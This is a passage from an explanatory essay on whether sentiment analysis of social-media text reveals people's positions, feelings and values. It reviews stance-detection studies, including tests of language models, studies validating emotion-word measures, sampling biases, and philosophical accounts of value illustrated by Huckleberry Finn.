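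| Tweets about Kavanaugh | 26% | 77% | 0.03 |

With the Kavanaugh figures, measuring support by tone would give 26 per cent for a group in which 90 per cent supported him, and 24 per cent for a group in which 10 per cent did. Bestvater and Monroe found much the same in practice. They estimated how conservative each Twitter user was from the accounts the user followed. Support for Kavanaugh rose steeply with conservatism when they measured stance directly, but the relationship disappeared when they used tone instead, and hardly anyone of any political persuasion appeared to support him.

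Even the best of the three factors can lead to mistakes. The great majority of the Women's March tweets supported the march, and about a fifth of those supportive tweets were negative in tone. Supporters therefore wrote 63 per cent of all the negative tweets, so treating negative tone as a sign of opposition would have misclassified most of them.

As with the bias from names, collecting more posts does not help. A researcher who knows s and c can reverse the formula and recover the true share, p = (q − 1 + c)/(s + c − 1). For the first town this gives (0.58 − 0.4)/0.2, or 90 per cent, which is correct. But finding s and c means labelling a sample of texts for stance by hand, and dividing by a small factor, s + c − 1, magnifies every other error. An error of one point in q becomes five points in p when the factor is 0.2, and about 35 points with the Kavanaugh factor.

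The formula also assumes that supporters and opponents write in the same way in both of the groups being compared. If they do not, apparent support can differ between the groups even when actual support is the same. Suppose that 70 per cent of residents in each of two towns support their night bus, and that specificity is 0.6 in both. In the first town the service is running well and 80 per cent of supporters' posts are positive, so apparent support is 68 per cent. In the second the council has just cut the service and only 30 per cent of supporters' posts are positive, so apparent support is 33 per cent. A council that read these scores as levels of support would wrongly conclude that most residents of the second town did not support the bus.

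### Asking for the position directly

Sentiment can still be a useful guide to opinion in customer reviews, where tone and position mostly coincide. A review judges one named product or service, the reviewer has usually just used it, and the positive words are mostly about it. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore both high, and the measured gap is close to the true one. Problems arise when researchers apply the method to political debate, where the target is often unstated and people on both sides may be angry.

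A researcher can now ask a language model for an author's position instead of inferring it from tone. Burnham compared models' answers with human stance labels for 2,390 tweets about politicians. When he asked for "sentiment", the models mostly returned valence. The two larger models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, matched the human labels far better when asked for stance than when asked for sentiment, and did worst when asked for valence. The smallest model, Llama-3 8B, identified stance poorly under every instruction.

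Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), in *Stay Tuned*, used a harder test, in which some tweets named both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. A tweet that praises one and attacks the other has a single overall tone, which cannot represent its opposite stances towards the two men. Two people rated each tweet's stance towards each candidate on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o's stance scores correlated with these ratings at 0.78 without any special training. For tweets that named both men, VADER's sentiment scores correlated with the ratings of stance towards Biden at −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o also did relatively poorly when the researchers asked it for sentiment instead of stance, especially on tweets that named both men.

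Newer results suggest that the best current models seldom confuse support with opposition. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested several models in September 2026 on 3,006 English texts about many subjects and on 2,584 Chinese conversations. Measured by mean F1 over "favour", "against" and "neutral", GPT-5.6 scored 78.1 on the English texts and 73.6 on the conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 74.5 and 72.4. In the conversations, GPT-5.6 confused favour with against only 35 times. In its other 620 errors, it either found a position where the human labellers saw none or missed one that they saw. Cheaper models were much less reliable, and Qwen3.8-Flash reversed the position 462 times. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

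Some of the remaining errors may come from disputed labels, which no program could match perfectly, rather than from flaws in the models. It is often debatable whether a vague remark contains a position. Before Mohammad and colleagues removed the disputed tweets, their labellers agreed with the majority view of a tweet's stance only 73 per cent of the time.

The models also do worse as the author becomes less direct. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) rated texts by how much a reader has to infer, for example whether the text names the target or whether the reader needs to know about some event. Among texts that expressed a position, accuracy was 76 per cent for the most direct, 61 per cent for the middle group and 32 per cent for the least direct. On the hardest tweets, a plain instruction did at least as well as longer reasoning, worked examples, background from Wikipedia or debates between several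 copies of a model. *SICI* used older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and the hardest group had only 131 texts, so the exact figures may not carry over. But its models also tended to answer "none" when the author was indirect, which fits GPT-5.6's errors around "neutral".

Such errors can bias a comparison if one side hints more than the other. Suppose opinion on the night bus is evenly divided. Supporters state their view openly, and a model recognises 90 per cent of their posts. Opponents prefer remarks about "certain people coming home at 3 a.m.", and the model recognises 60 per cent of theirs and labels the rest neutral. Support then appears to be 60 per cent among the posts with a recognised position, even though the model has not assigned anyone the opposite view.

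It is less clear whether tone still influences language models when someone asks them for stance. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) describes two biases that researchers have found in these models: they tend to label positive texts as favourable and negative texts as opposed, and they treat some targets more favourably than others. Hartland, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *What You Say and How You Say It*, treated the first bias as an open question and set out to test it on hand-labelled political texts in nine European languages. A researcher can guard against both biases by labelling a few hundred texts by hand and checking the model's errors separately for positive and negative texts, and for each target.

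A good current model can usually infer an author's position from a text if the target is clearly named, the author is reasonably direct, and the researcher asks for the position rather than the tone. But someone has to choose the targets, and a stance detector that looks only for views on the night bus will miss a resident's concern about street lighting. A sentiment score doesn't require a target, which is part of its appeal to anyone hoping to discover what people care about without asking them.

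A correctly detected stance is still only a position on one issue. Two residents may both judge local spending by whether it is fair, yet one supports a night bus because shift workers have no other way home, while the other opposes it because the whole town pays for a service that few people use. A stance detector would correctly place them on opposite sides, but its output would not show the standard they share.

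## Whether people feel what they write, and whose words are counted

Someone who writes "I'm furious that they cut the night bus again" may not be furious. They may be mildly annoyed and fond of strong language, or they may be frightened of walking home and find anger easier to admit. Dodds and colleagues acknowledge that their instrument, the Hedonometer, measures only how people appear to others, not what individuals or populations feel inside.

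Testing whether people feel the emotions they express requires a record of feeling that does not come from the text. In practice this means asking people, although they may misremember their feelings or prefer not to admit them. Comparing several programs with each other does not test this, because they could all agree that a post is angry when its author is not. For example, *Partisan and Geographic Variation in Emotional Responses to COVID-19 Vaccination* scored posts with a list of emotion words, then ran two neural classifiers on a random 28,075 of them. The paper took the satisfactory agreement as support for using the list to follow a population's emotions.

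### Emotion words and reported feelings

*Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies comparing what young adults posted on Facebook with how they felt. The studies used experience sampling, in which researchers prompt people during the day to report how they feel. The volunteers in the deposited data came from the United States and the Netherlands and took part for 6 to 14 days.

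The volunteers' reported feelings did not predict the emotion words in their posts, or vice versa. When Kross and colleagues simulated having many more observations, statistically significant relationships appeared, but in three of the six models they were in the wrong direction.

Readers' ratings of the posts' emotional tone consistently predicted how the writers felt, so the posts did contain emotional information that word counting missed.

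Word counts fail on ordinary talk as well as on public writing, where people choose their words for an audience. Warren (2019), in *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier*, describes a study in which Jessie Sun and colleagues had 185 American students wear a recorder that captured 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes for a week. Four times a day, the students reported their emotions over the past hour. The researchers transcribed the speech and counted its emotion words with LIWC. The counts were unrelated to the students' reported moods, but the impressions of assistants who listened to the recordings were related to them. The listeners could also hear intonation and volume, and they would not have been misled by "it was pretty terrible", where LIWC counts "pretty" as a positive word.

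Word counts do slightly better when researchers add up a person's posts over months and compare them with something that changes more slowly, such as life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of their life. In *Do Facebook Status Updates Reflect Subjective Well-Being?* (2015), Liu, Tov and colleagues collected a year of status updates, about 134,000 in all, from 1,124 people who had completed a life satisfaction questionnaire with items such as "I am satisfied with my life". Positive words were unrelated to life satisfaction, even over the full year. People who used more negative words in the latest three months tended to be a little less satisfied (a correlation of −0.145), but negative words from ten to twelve months earlier had no significant correlation with satisfaction.

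*Sharing feelings online* (Settanni and Marengo, 2015) found a similar pattern among 201 adults in northern Italy. Those with higher levels of depression or anxiety expressed negative emotions on Facebook more often.

These signals are weak, since a correlation of −0.145 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction. Programs that learn from examples instead of counting listed words do better, but not well enough to measure one person's feelings. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) tested several methods on 2,321 Facebook users who had answered questions about their well-being. LIWC's positive words correlated with well-being at 0.04. The trained programs' estimates all correlated with well-being in the expected direction, but at less than 0.25, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation at most.

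*The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media* is more favourable to trained programs, calling them accurate and a promising alternative to surveys. Correlations of this size can be useful for comparing the averages of large groups, but a council can't use them to determine whether a particular resident is miserable. A current language model probably processes a post more like Kross and colleagues' human judges than like a word list, so it should do better than word counts. Its results would still depend on what the author chose to include in the post.

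### Facebook's happiness index

Mistakes about individuals might cancel out across millions of people. Kramer (2010), in *An unobtrusive behavioral model of "gross national happiness"*, tracked the emotion words of about 100 million Facebook users and scored each day by the standardised difference between their use of positive and negative words. The index rose on national holidays and towards the end of the week, and fell when Michael Jackson died. Kramer also reported that people's word use correlated with their life satisfaction.

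Greetings could produce the holiday peaks without any change in mood. Harbin, in *Gross National Happiness Index on Facebook*, asked whether Thanksgiving scored as happier than Christmas only because people write "Happy Thanksgiving" but "Merry Christmas".

*Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?* (Wang, Kosinski and colleagues, 2014) compared the index with a questionnaire on life satisfaction. An average of 34 Facebook users answered the questionnaire each day for a year, and the researchers compared the results with the index by day, week, month, quarter and half-year. The correlation was negative and not statistically significant. Satisfaction was somewhat higher when status updates contained more negative words. The researchers concluded that the index measures neither mood nor well-being.

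Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion requires. Liu and colleagues object that 34 people a day are too few, and a rough calculation supports this. Life satisfaction in Liu and colleagues' data has a standard deviation of 1.37 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the average of 34 people has a random error of about 0.23 (1.37/√34). The true average for all Facebook users presumably changes by much less than that from day to day, so the daily comparison could hardly have found a relationship. Pooling each quarter's answers reduces the error to about 0.02 but leaves only four points to compare.

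Wang and colleagues also measured people's satisfaction with their lives, which differs from their mood that day, so a good index of daily mood could fail this test.

### Happy words in unhappy counties

Jaidka and colleagues used a far larger survey, a Gallup poll with about 1.7 million answers from between 2009 and 2015. They compared its averages for life satisfaction, happiness, worry and sadness in 1,208 American counties with more than a billion tweets with known locations.

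Counties where people used more positive words tended to have lower life satisfaction. LIWC's positive words correlated with life satisfaction at −0.21, and the Hedonometer's word list at −0.27. Both also correlated negatively with happiness and positively with sadness. A city that ranked its districts by either measure would tend to put them in the wrong order. Lists of negative words correlated in the expected directions.

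A few very common words caused much of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive words that LIWC counted, and people in poorer, less happy counties used them more. "Lol" can signal amusement, flirting, irony or sympathy, among other things. The negative words "frustrating", "embarrassing" and "critical" were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more.

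When Jaidka and colleagues removed these three words from LIWC's list, its correlation with happiness went from −0.13 to 0.13. Removing 15 words from the Hedonometer's list took its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. Some improvement was almost certain, because they chose words they had already found to track low well-being. It is still remarkable that removing three words could reverse the sign of a correlation. Both corrected correlations are small.

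Trained programs did much better. Their scores all correlated with life satisfaction and happiness in the expected direction. One trained directly on county tweets and the Gallup answers reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64.

A program can predict well-being from language without detecting feeling. People in prosperous places mention taxes and mortgages more often and also report more satisfaction, so the program can treat "mortgages" as a sign of well-being even if the people who mention them don't enjoy having them. When Jaidka and colleagues took income and education into account, most of the relationships between language and well-being shrank considerably, though some trained programs still captured a little about happiness that income and education did not explain.

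A high score for a county full of homeowners means that its residents are probably doing well, but it does not show that they feel warmly towards anything they mention. This matters little for estimating well-being where there is no survey, but it matters a great deal for finding out what people feel strongly about.

### Twenty days in Austria

In *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (2022), Pellert, Metzler and colleagues followed one community over time and got a very different result. For 20 days in November 2020, the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* asked readers below every article on its website whether their mood the previous day had been good or bad, and received 268,128 answers. The researchers compared the daily share of good moods with the tone of posts in the newspaper's discussion forum, which they measured by averaging the results of a German version of LIWC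 and a trained classifier.

The correlation was 0.93. The text also accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in day-to-day changes in mood. All the site's readers saw the question, including those who never posted, so the tone of the posts apparently reflected the mood of many silent readers too.

The researchers then repeated the analysis with tweets by Austrian users, using a method they had registered in advance. The correlation was 0.63, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.84. It rose to 0.90 when they assumed that tweets lagged the survey by a day and relaxed a limit on how many followers an account could have. They adopted both changes after seeing the data, so 0.63 is the safer figure.

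The trial lasted only twenty days, and the effective number of observations is even smaller because neighbouring scores share much of their text. Pellert and colleagues averaged the text over three-day windows, since answers about "yesterday" can reflect the days on either side. The period was also unusually favourable because Austria was in a lockdown with high numbers of COVID-19 cases, which gave people a common reason for their moods to rise and fall. The forum and Twitter scores kept moving together over more than a year (their correlation was 0.53), but nobody surveyed readers about their mood for most of that time.

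### Why the correlations disagree

The studies measured different things in different ways, as the table shows.

| Study | Text measure | Self-report | Compared across | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kross and colleagues | Emotion words on Facebook | Feelings during the day | Reports and posts | No reliable link |
| Liu and colleagues | Positive words, latest three months | Life satisfaction | 1,124 people | 0.04, not significant |
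| Liu and colleagues | Negative words, latest three months | Life satisfaction | 1,124 people | −0.15 |
| Wang and colleagues | Facebook's index | Life satisfaction | Days to half-years | Negative, not significant |
| Jaidka and colleagues | LIWC's positive words | Life satisfaction | 1,208 counties | −0.21 |
| Jaidka and colleagues | Hedonometer's word list | Life satisfaction | 1,208 counties | −0.27 |
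| Jaidka and colleagues | Program trained on county surveys | Gallup measures | 1,208 counties | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Pellert and colleagues | Word list and classifier, forum | Previous day's mood | 20 days | 0.93 |
| Pellert and colleagues | Word list and classifier, Twitter | Previous day's mood | 20 days | 0.63 |

Pellert and colleagues suggest that daily text suits passing moods better than slow-moving judgements such as life satisfaction. That probably explains part of the difference. But the word lists also gave wrong estimates of counties' happiness, and Kross and colleagues found no relationship between people's posts and their feelings on the same days.

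The method matters too, since trained programs did better than word lists on the same county tweets. But in Austria the word list alone reached 0.74 on the forum, though Pellert and colleagues had first removed "love", "good", "LOL" and a few other words from the list.

What most distinguishes the Austrian study is that it compared a large community with itself. A simple model shows why this helps. Suppose that a community's average text score on a given day is

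score = a + bM + d + e

where

- M is the community's average mood that day, and b is how strongly mood affects what people write;
- a is the community's writing habits, such as how often people say "lol";
- d is the effect of words that the day's news puts into many posts at once;
- e is the average of the random errors in individual posts.

When two places are compared, the difference in a remains. For example, suppose b is 0.2 in two towns, and d and e are zero. The first town has an average mood of 5.5 and a = 5.0, so it scores 5.0 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 6.1. The second has an average mood of 7.5 and a = 4.2, so it scores 4.2 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 5.7. The less happy town scores higher, even though people within each town write more positively when they feel better. Something like this probably happened with the American counties.

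In a comparison of one town on two days, a is the same on both days, so it cancels out. A rise in the score then means a rise in mood, if b is positive and d stays small.

Averaging deals with e. Suppose that the community's mood moves the score by 0.1 on a typical day, while the random error in a single post is 1. The expected correlation between mood and the average score of n posts is

r = 0.1 / √(0.1² + 1²/n)

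For one post a day this is about 0.10, and for a thousand it is about 0.95. The same program can therefore give poor results for individuals and excellent ones for a community. It also follows that the method works best when mood varies a lot, as it did in Austria that November.

Averaging removes only independent errors, and posts on a social network often influence each other. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook updates and of their friends' updates in cities where it was not raining. Whether the friends caught some of the mood or only the way of writing, their posts were not independent, so a million such posts provide less evidence than a million independent ones would.

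### The day Osama bin Laden died

Shared vocabulary, the d in the model, can outweigh everything else, as it did in the Hedonometer's record low on the day of the news about bin Laden, described earlier. If that score measured mood, Twitter's users felt worse that day than when the financial system was collapsing or when an earthquake and tsunami devastated Japan, which is hard to believe.

Dodds and colleagues provide a way to trace such results to particular words. A word's contribution to the difference between a day and its surrounding weeks is

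(word's value − usual average score) × (word's share that day − its usual share)

If the usual average is 6, for illustration, "terrorist", at 1.30, is 4.7 below it, while "laughter", at 8.50, is only 2.5 above it. When the share of "terrorist" rises by 0.2 percentage points, the day's score falls by 4.7 × 0.002, or about 0.009. The share of "laughter" would have to rise by nearly 0.4 points to cancel this out. Few people who welcome a killing will write twice as many words about their pleasure as about the killing itself.

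Three days earlier, the wedding of Prince William and Catherine Middleton had become the only one-off event in the series to stand out as happy. Many people no doubt enjoyed it, but complaints about the coverage would also have contained the word "wedding". In June 2010 the Hedonometer dropped when Germany beat England 4–1 in the football World Cup, although the result presumably delighted Germans.

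The Hedonometer therefore detects that something has happened, and often whether the event is conventionally good or bad, but it cannot reliably show whether people welcomed it. Pellert and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by deleting words such as "treatment" and "heal" from their list of positive words, since everyone uses them during a pandemic. But a researcher has to know in advance which word counts the news will distort, or look at the words afterwards and judge whether the result makes sense.

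### What people show, and what readers see in it

Even a program that understood every sentence could analyze only what people choose to post. Liu and colleagues found that positive words were about twice as common as negative ones in their sample, and they attribute this to self-presentation, the effort to make a good impression. If nearly everyone posts cheerfully, positive words cannot be used to tell happy people from unhappy ones. Negative words are more informative because people feel less pressure to use them.

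People's audience also affects how much they reveal. *Once more with feeling*, an analysis of millions of Facebook updates in which people labelled their own feelings, shows that people with larger and more diverse friend networks share fewer emotions. A resident with forty close friends online may therefore say more about a bad week than a shopkeeper whose customers follow her, and the difference between their posts would reflect their audiences more than how bad their weeks were.

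What people write can differ from what they feel even when they are sincere. In *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*, Facebook posts that mentioned chores had a sentiment 0.30 standard deviations above average. In an earlier study that asked people how they felt while doing chores, the figure was 0.21 below average. Both measurements can be correct, because people may well be bored while washing up but pleased to have finished, and they are more likely to post afterwards.

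Readers also misjudge what writers feel. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, contacted people soon after they had tweeted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the tweets and judged how outraged the writers were. They systematically saw more outrage than the writers reported, especially if they used social media a lot to learn about politics. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to think that the whole group was angrier and more hostile to its opponents.

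This is consistent with the finding that human judges can predict authors' feelings, because judges can rank authors by anger roughly correctly and still overestimate how angry all of them are. Adding two points of outrage to the rating of every tweet, for example, would not change the correlation between the ratings and the authors' feelings. A classifier trained on such judgements will probably reproduce the exaggeration, and a high correlation will not reveal it.

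Under social pressure, people may also publicly express preferences they do not privately hold. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). It is a more serious problem than ordinary self-presentation for anyone studying values, because it can make an unpopular policy look popular.

Kuran's account also explains why public opinion can seem to reverse overnight. Suppose ten residents of a company town all want the night bus back, but the company opposes it. One will say so regardless, two will speak once two others have, and the remaining seven will wait for 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others respectively. Only the first person speaks, so an analysis of local posts finds almost no demand for the bus. Then one of the two who were waiting for two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That makes two speakers, which is enough for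 the next person, and so on until all ten have spoken. Text from the town would show a large change in opinion, although nobody has changed their mind about the bus. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone.

People misrepresent their views in surveys too, but answering anonymously is less risky than posting under their own names. Where speaking openly is dangerous, even very good text analysis will mainly measure what is safe to say.

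### Whose words are counted

A small share of users writes most of the text available for analysis. In *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, Wojcik and Hughes of the Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80 per cent of American adults' tweets.

With these proportions, a minority can look like a majority. Suppose that 80 per cent of the most active tenth of users oppose the night bus, but only 30 per cent of everyone else do, and that everyone's posts reflect their views. Opponents make up 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 35 per cent of the users, but they write 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 70 per cent of the posts. If a platform ranks posts by the reactions they get, collecting only the most visible ones may distort the picture further.

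Researchers can correct for this by averaging each person's posts and giving every person equal weight. They can also reweight people by age, sex, income and education to match the census. When Jaidka and colleagues did so for their counties, the correlations changed by less than 0.10, so unrepresentative demographics were not the main reason the correlations for happy words had the wrong sign.

But reweighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers know. It cannot make people who complain online represent neighbours of the same age and income who never do. In the Austrian study, the tone of a newspaper's active posters followed the mood of its wider readership, which is encouraging. Both groups had chosen the same newspaper, though, and its users were more often male, young, highly educated and from Vienna than Austrians in general. Bad news can also lower the mood of people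 who otherwise disagree, so a sample that tracks mood well enough may still be a poor guide to what people want.

Dodds and colleagues counted tweets from news organisations, the White House and automated accounts in the same way as tweets from ordinary people.

Governments can also pay people to write positive posts. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, used leaked emails from a local propaganda office to identify more than 43,000 posts that officials had written while posing as ordinary citizens. They estimated that such writers produce about 448 million posts a year across China. The posts mostly praise the country and its history rather than argue, and they come in bursts when the authorities want to distract from something else. A sentiment program would correctly label most of them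 as positive, so its daily average could rise just when people had most reason to be angry.

A newer problem is that a person with a real complaint may have let a language model choose the words. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 models had written or revised about 18 per cent of the text in American consumers' complaints about financial companies. The share appears to be higher for web articles. The marketing firm Graphite (2025), in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, ran a detection program on 65,000 English-language articles and classified about half of the recent ones as machine-written.

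Neither figure covers social media posts, and both are probably out of date as more people use the models. Detection programs also make mistakes, which matters more for Graphite's estimate because Graphite classifies articles one at a time, while Liang and colleagues estimate a share for a whole collection.

Suppose the resident asks a model to turn the night-bus sentence into a letter to the council. The letter might say that they are "disappointed by the recent reduction in service". A program looking for the resident's position would still find the request for the bus, but the fury would be missing, and the milder tone isn't evidence that the resident is less angry. If thousands of residents do the same, their letters will differ less in tone than their feelings do, and a council that sorts letters by strength of feeling will partly be sorting them by whether the writer used a model.

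## Whether feeling strongly about something is valuing it

Suppose a reader knows that the resident who wrote "I'm furious that they cut the night bus again" really is furious. The fury might show what the resident values, meaning a standard they hold and would endorse on reflection. It might also show that the town has lost something valuable. Philosophers have argued mostly about whether feelings reveal what is valuable, while people who study texts usually want to know what the writers value. The philosophers' theories bear on both questions, but they support different inferences.

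### Four theories that tie value to feeling

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that moral distinctions come from feeling and not from reason. He thought that people who examine a murder find only motives, thoughts and actions until they turn to their own feeling of disapproval, where they find its wickedness. If this view, known as sentimentalism, is right, evidence of someone's disapproval is also evidence of their moral judgement, although Hume did not think that every feeling counts as moral.

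A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson developed a more radical view, emotivism, in the 1930s and 1940s. They held that "Cutting the night bus was wrong" mainly expresses the speaker's disapproval and, as Stevenson stressed, invites others to share it. Expressing an attitude differs from reporting one. "I am in pain" reports a feeling, so it is false if the speaker feels no pain, whereas "Ouch!" expresses one and can be insincere but not false. Likewise, "I'm furious that they cut the night bus" reports an emotion, while "They've cut the night bus, the idiots!" expresses one, as emotivists think calling something wrong does.

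Emotivism treats moral judgements as expressions of feeling, which sentiment analysis can detect, but it doesn't imply that every expressed feeling is a moral judgement. Someone who mutters "Ugh, rain" expresses displeasure without making a moral judgement. The emotivists' successors, the expressivists, therefore have to say which attitudes count as moral. Kauppinen (2009), in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, describes their long struggle to do so without arguing in a circle, because there seems to be no special moral feeling. If moral disapproval has no feeling of its own, a program that detects only feelings cannot identify it.

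Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, uses one of his own dislikes to explain the difference between disliking and disapproving. People who grin constantly annoy him, but he doesn't think they are making a mistake, and he would consider giving up the annoyance if he had a way and a reason to. Disapproving of people means thinking they have gone wrong, so it is much harder to treat disapproval as a quirk one could do without. A resident could complain as irritably about a councillor's grin as about a councillor's lies, so the irritation in a post doesn't by itself show whether the writer disapproves.

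Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring, among others, compare emotions with perceptions. Fear presents a dog as dangerous, much as sight presents it as large. Both emotions and perceptions can persist when people know better. Olson (2023), reviewing Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson's book *Rational Sentimentalism*, gives the example of people who are afraid of flying even though they know that a plane crash is much less likely than a car crash. On the perceptual theory, the resident's fury shows how the cut strikes them, which may differ from what they believe about it. *The Primacy of the Passions* rejects the comparison with perception and argues that value comes from the order that reflection and deliberation impose on desire.

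Fitting-attitude theories define the valuable as whatever merits a certain response. A shameful act, for example, is one that merits shame, whether or not anyone feels it. In the interview *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science* (Scarantino, 2016), D'Arms defends a version of this theory for values such as the funny, the shameful and the dangerous. Eating a cherry carries some risk of choking, yet few people would call it dangerous. A risk has to be likely enough and bad enough to count as a danger, and the probabilities alone don't determine where that threshold lies. Two people can agree on how often heading a football causes concussion and still disagree about whether it is dangerous for children. D'Arms thinks they disagree about whether the risk merits fear.

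On this theory, feeling is part of what a value is, but nobody can find values by counting feelings. D'Arms says that a survey cannot settle what is shameful, because people who argue about it are not arguing about how many of them feel ashamed. For the same reason, an analysis of a million posts cannot settle it either.

| Theory | What a feeling is | What real fury about the night bus supports |
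|---|---|---|
| Hume's sentimentalism | The source of moral judgement, after correction | The writer may judge the cut to be wrong |
| Emotivism | An attitude that a moral judgement expresses | The writer has a negative attitude, which may not be a moral one |
| Perceptual theory | An appearance of value, which can mislead | The cut strikes the writer as bad |
| Fitting-attitude theory | A response that its object may or may not merit | The writer is angry, and the cut may or may not merit anger |

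### Wanting something without valuing it

Gary Watson argued in 1975 that people can want things they do not value at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The urge can be intense even though he sees nothing good in hurting the opponent, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. Watson defined people's values as the principles and aims they would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. On this account, a message the player typed in the changing room would be poor evidence of his values, because he might still have been angry when he wrote it.

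Harry Frankfurt drew a similar distinction in 1971 by asking which desires people want to have. Two addicts may crave a drug equally, but one is happy with the craving while the other hates it and wants his desire to quit to prevail. Their pleas for the drug might sound the same, but Frankfurt held that only the willing addict identifies with the craving. Watson objected that a desire about a desire is only another desire, so it has no special authority. He thought what matters is the addict's judgement about what is worth wanting.

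Lewis (2009, first published in 1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, also requires understanding. He defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For him, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when people imagine it as fully as they can. For quiet streets to meet this definition, a neighbour who wants the bus gone for their sake would have to imagine those streets as fully as possible, including the walk home through them after a late shift, and still want to want them.

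One of Frankfurt's examples is a problem for this definition. A doctor wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but he has no wish to take it. He desires to desire the drug, yet he does not seem to value it. A defender of Lewis can reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means, and that valuing the drug would require wanting the craving for its own sake.

What people want to feel also appears to be related to their values. *Desired Emotions Across Cultures* reports on 2,328 people in eight samples from different world regions. Those who endorsed power and similar values wanted to feel more anger and pride. Those who endorsed benevolence and similar values wanted more empathy and compassion, and those who endorsed tradition and similar values wanted more calmness and less fear. These patterns were independent of differences in the emotions people actually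 experienced. A study that recorded only people's actual feelings would therefore miss part of the connection between their emotions and their values.

In an interview with the magazine 3:AM, Samuel Scheffler describes valuing as a combination of dispositions. People who value something believe it is valuable, are liable to feel emotions about it that depend on the situation, and treat facts about it as reasons to act. Someone who values a friendship, for example, is pleased by the friend's success, hurt by a betrayal and ready to visit when the friend is ill.

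If Scheffler is right, fury is evidence of valuing, but one episode is only a small part of the pattern. A reader would also want to see the resident worried when the transport budget shrinks, relieved when the bus returns and willing to sign a petition. All of this could appear in the resident's posts over a year, but a sentiment average would hide it because the posts expressing relief would cancel out those expressing fury. The resident could end up with the same average as someone who never thinks about the bus.

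### What Huckleberry Finn values

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) discusses a character whose feelings conflict with the morality he professes. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has never heard anyone question slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck comes to believe he is helping rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done him no harm. He is horrified when Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he cannot buy them.

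Huck decides to report Jim and sets off for the shore in a canoe. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. He thinks he has been weak and wicked.

As Bennett points out, all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck believes that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that he himself owes her better treatment. When he protects Jim, he fails to do what he believes is right. He hasn't decided that friendship matters more than property, or that a person cannot be owned.

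The tone of Huck's account is a poor guide to this conflict. He feels "light as a feather" after deciding to turn Jim in, and "bad and low" after saving him. A program that matched his feelings to his choices would classify him as favouring Jim's return to slavery. That is what his conscience tells him to do, but the program would miss the sympathy that led him to protect Jim. Huck realises he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up.

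The theories differ on which side of the conflict is Huck's value. By Watson's test, Huck values returning Jim, since that is what he would call right in a cool moment. Scheffler's account gives a mixed answer, because Huck has many of the emotions of someone who values Jim's freedom, but he doesn't believe he should help Jim escape and doesn't treat Jim's situation as a reason to. The answer on Lewis's test is uncertain, because Huck would have to imagine fully what slavery means for Jim and his family, and he might then want to be a person who wants Jim to be free.

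Endorsing a value "on reflection" is ambiguous here too. If someone had asked Huck that night, he would have endorsed returning Jim. Nobody can say what he would endorse after thinking hard about slavery, because he avoids doing so. Instead he gives up on morality and resolves to do whatever is handiest at the time. Bennett describes an option Huck overlooked, revising his principles in light of his sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen did something like this when fighting in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near pacifist.

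It is probably best not to assign Huck a single value. He professes a rule about property and cares about Jim without endorsing that care, and reporting only one of these leaves out something important. Philosophers also disagree about how much credit he deserves. James Montmarquet argued that Huck's action is not praiseworthy, because he lacks the moral belief that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this argument.

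Sympathy does not always show what a person values. One of Bennett's cases is Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who organised the murder of millions of people and praised his men for doing this work without losing their human feelings. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a deep division in his mind. He seems to have been distressed by what he was doing, but he regarded the distress as a burden to bear and continued. Treating that distress as one of his values would mean crediting him with valuing the people he was killing.

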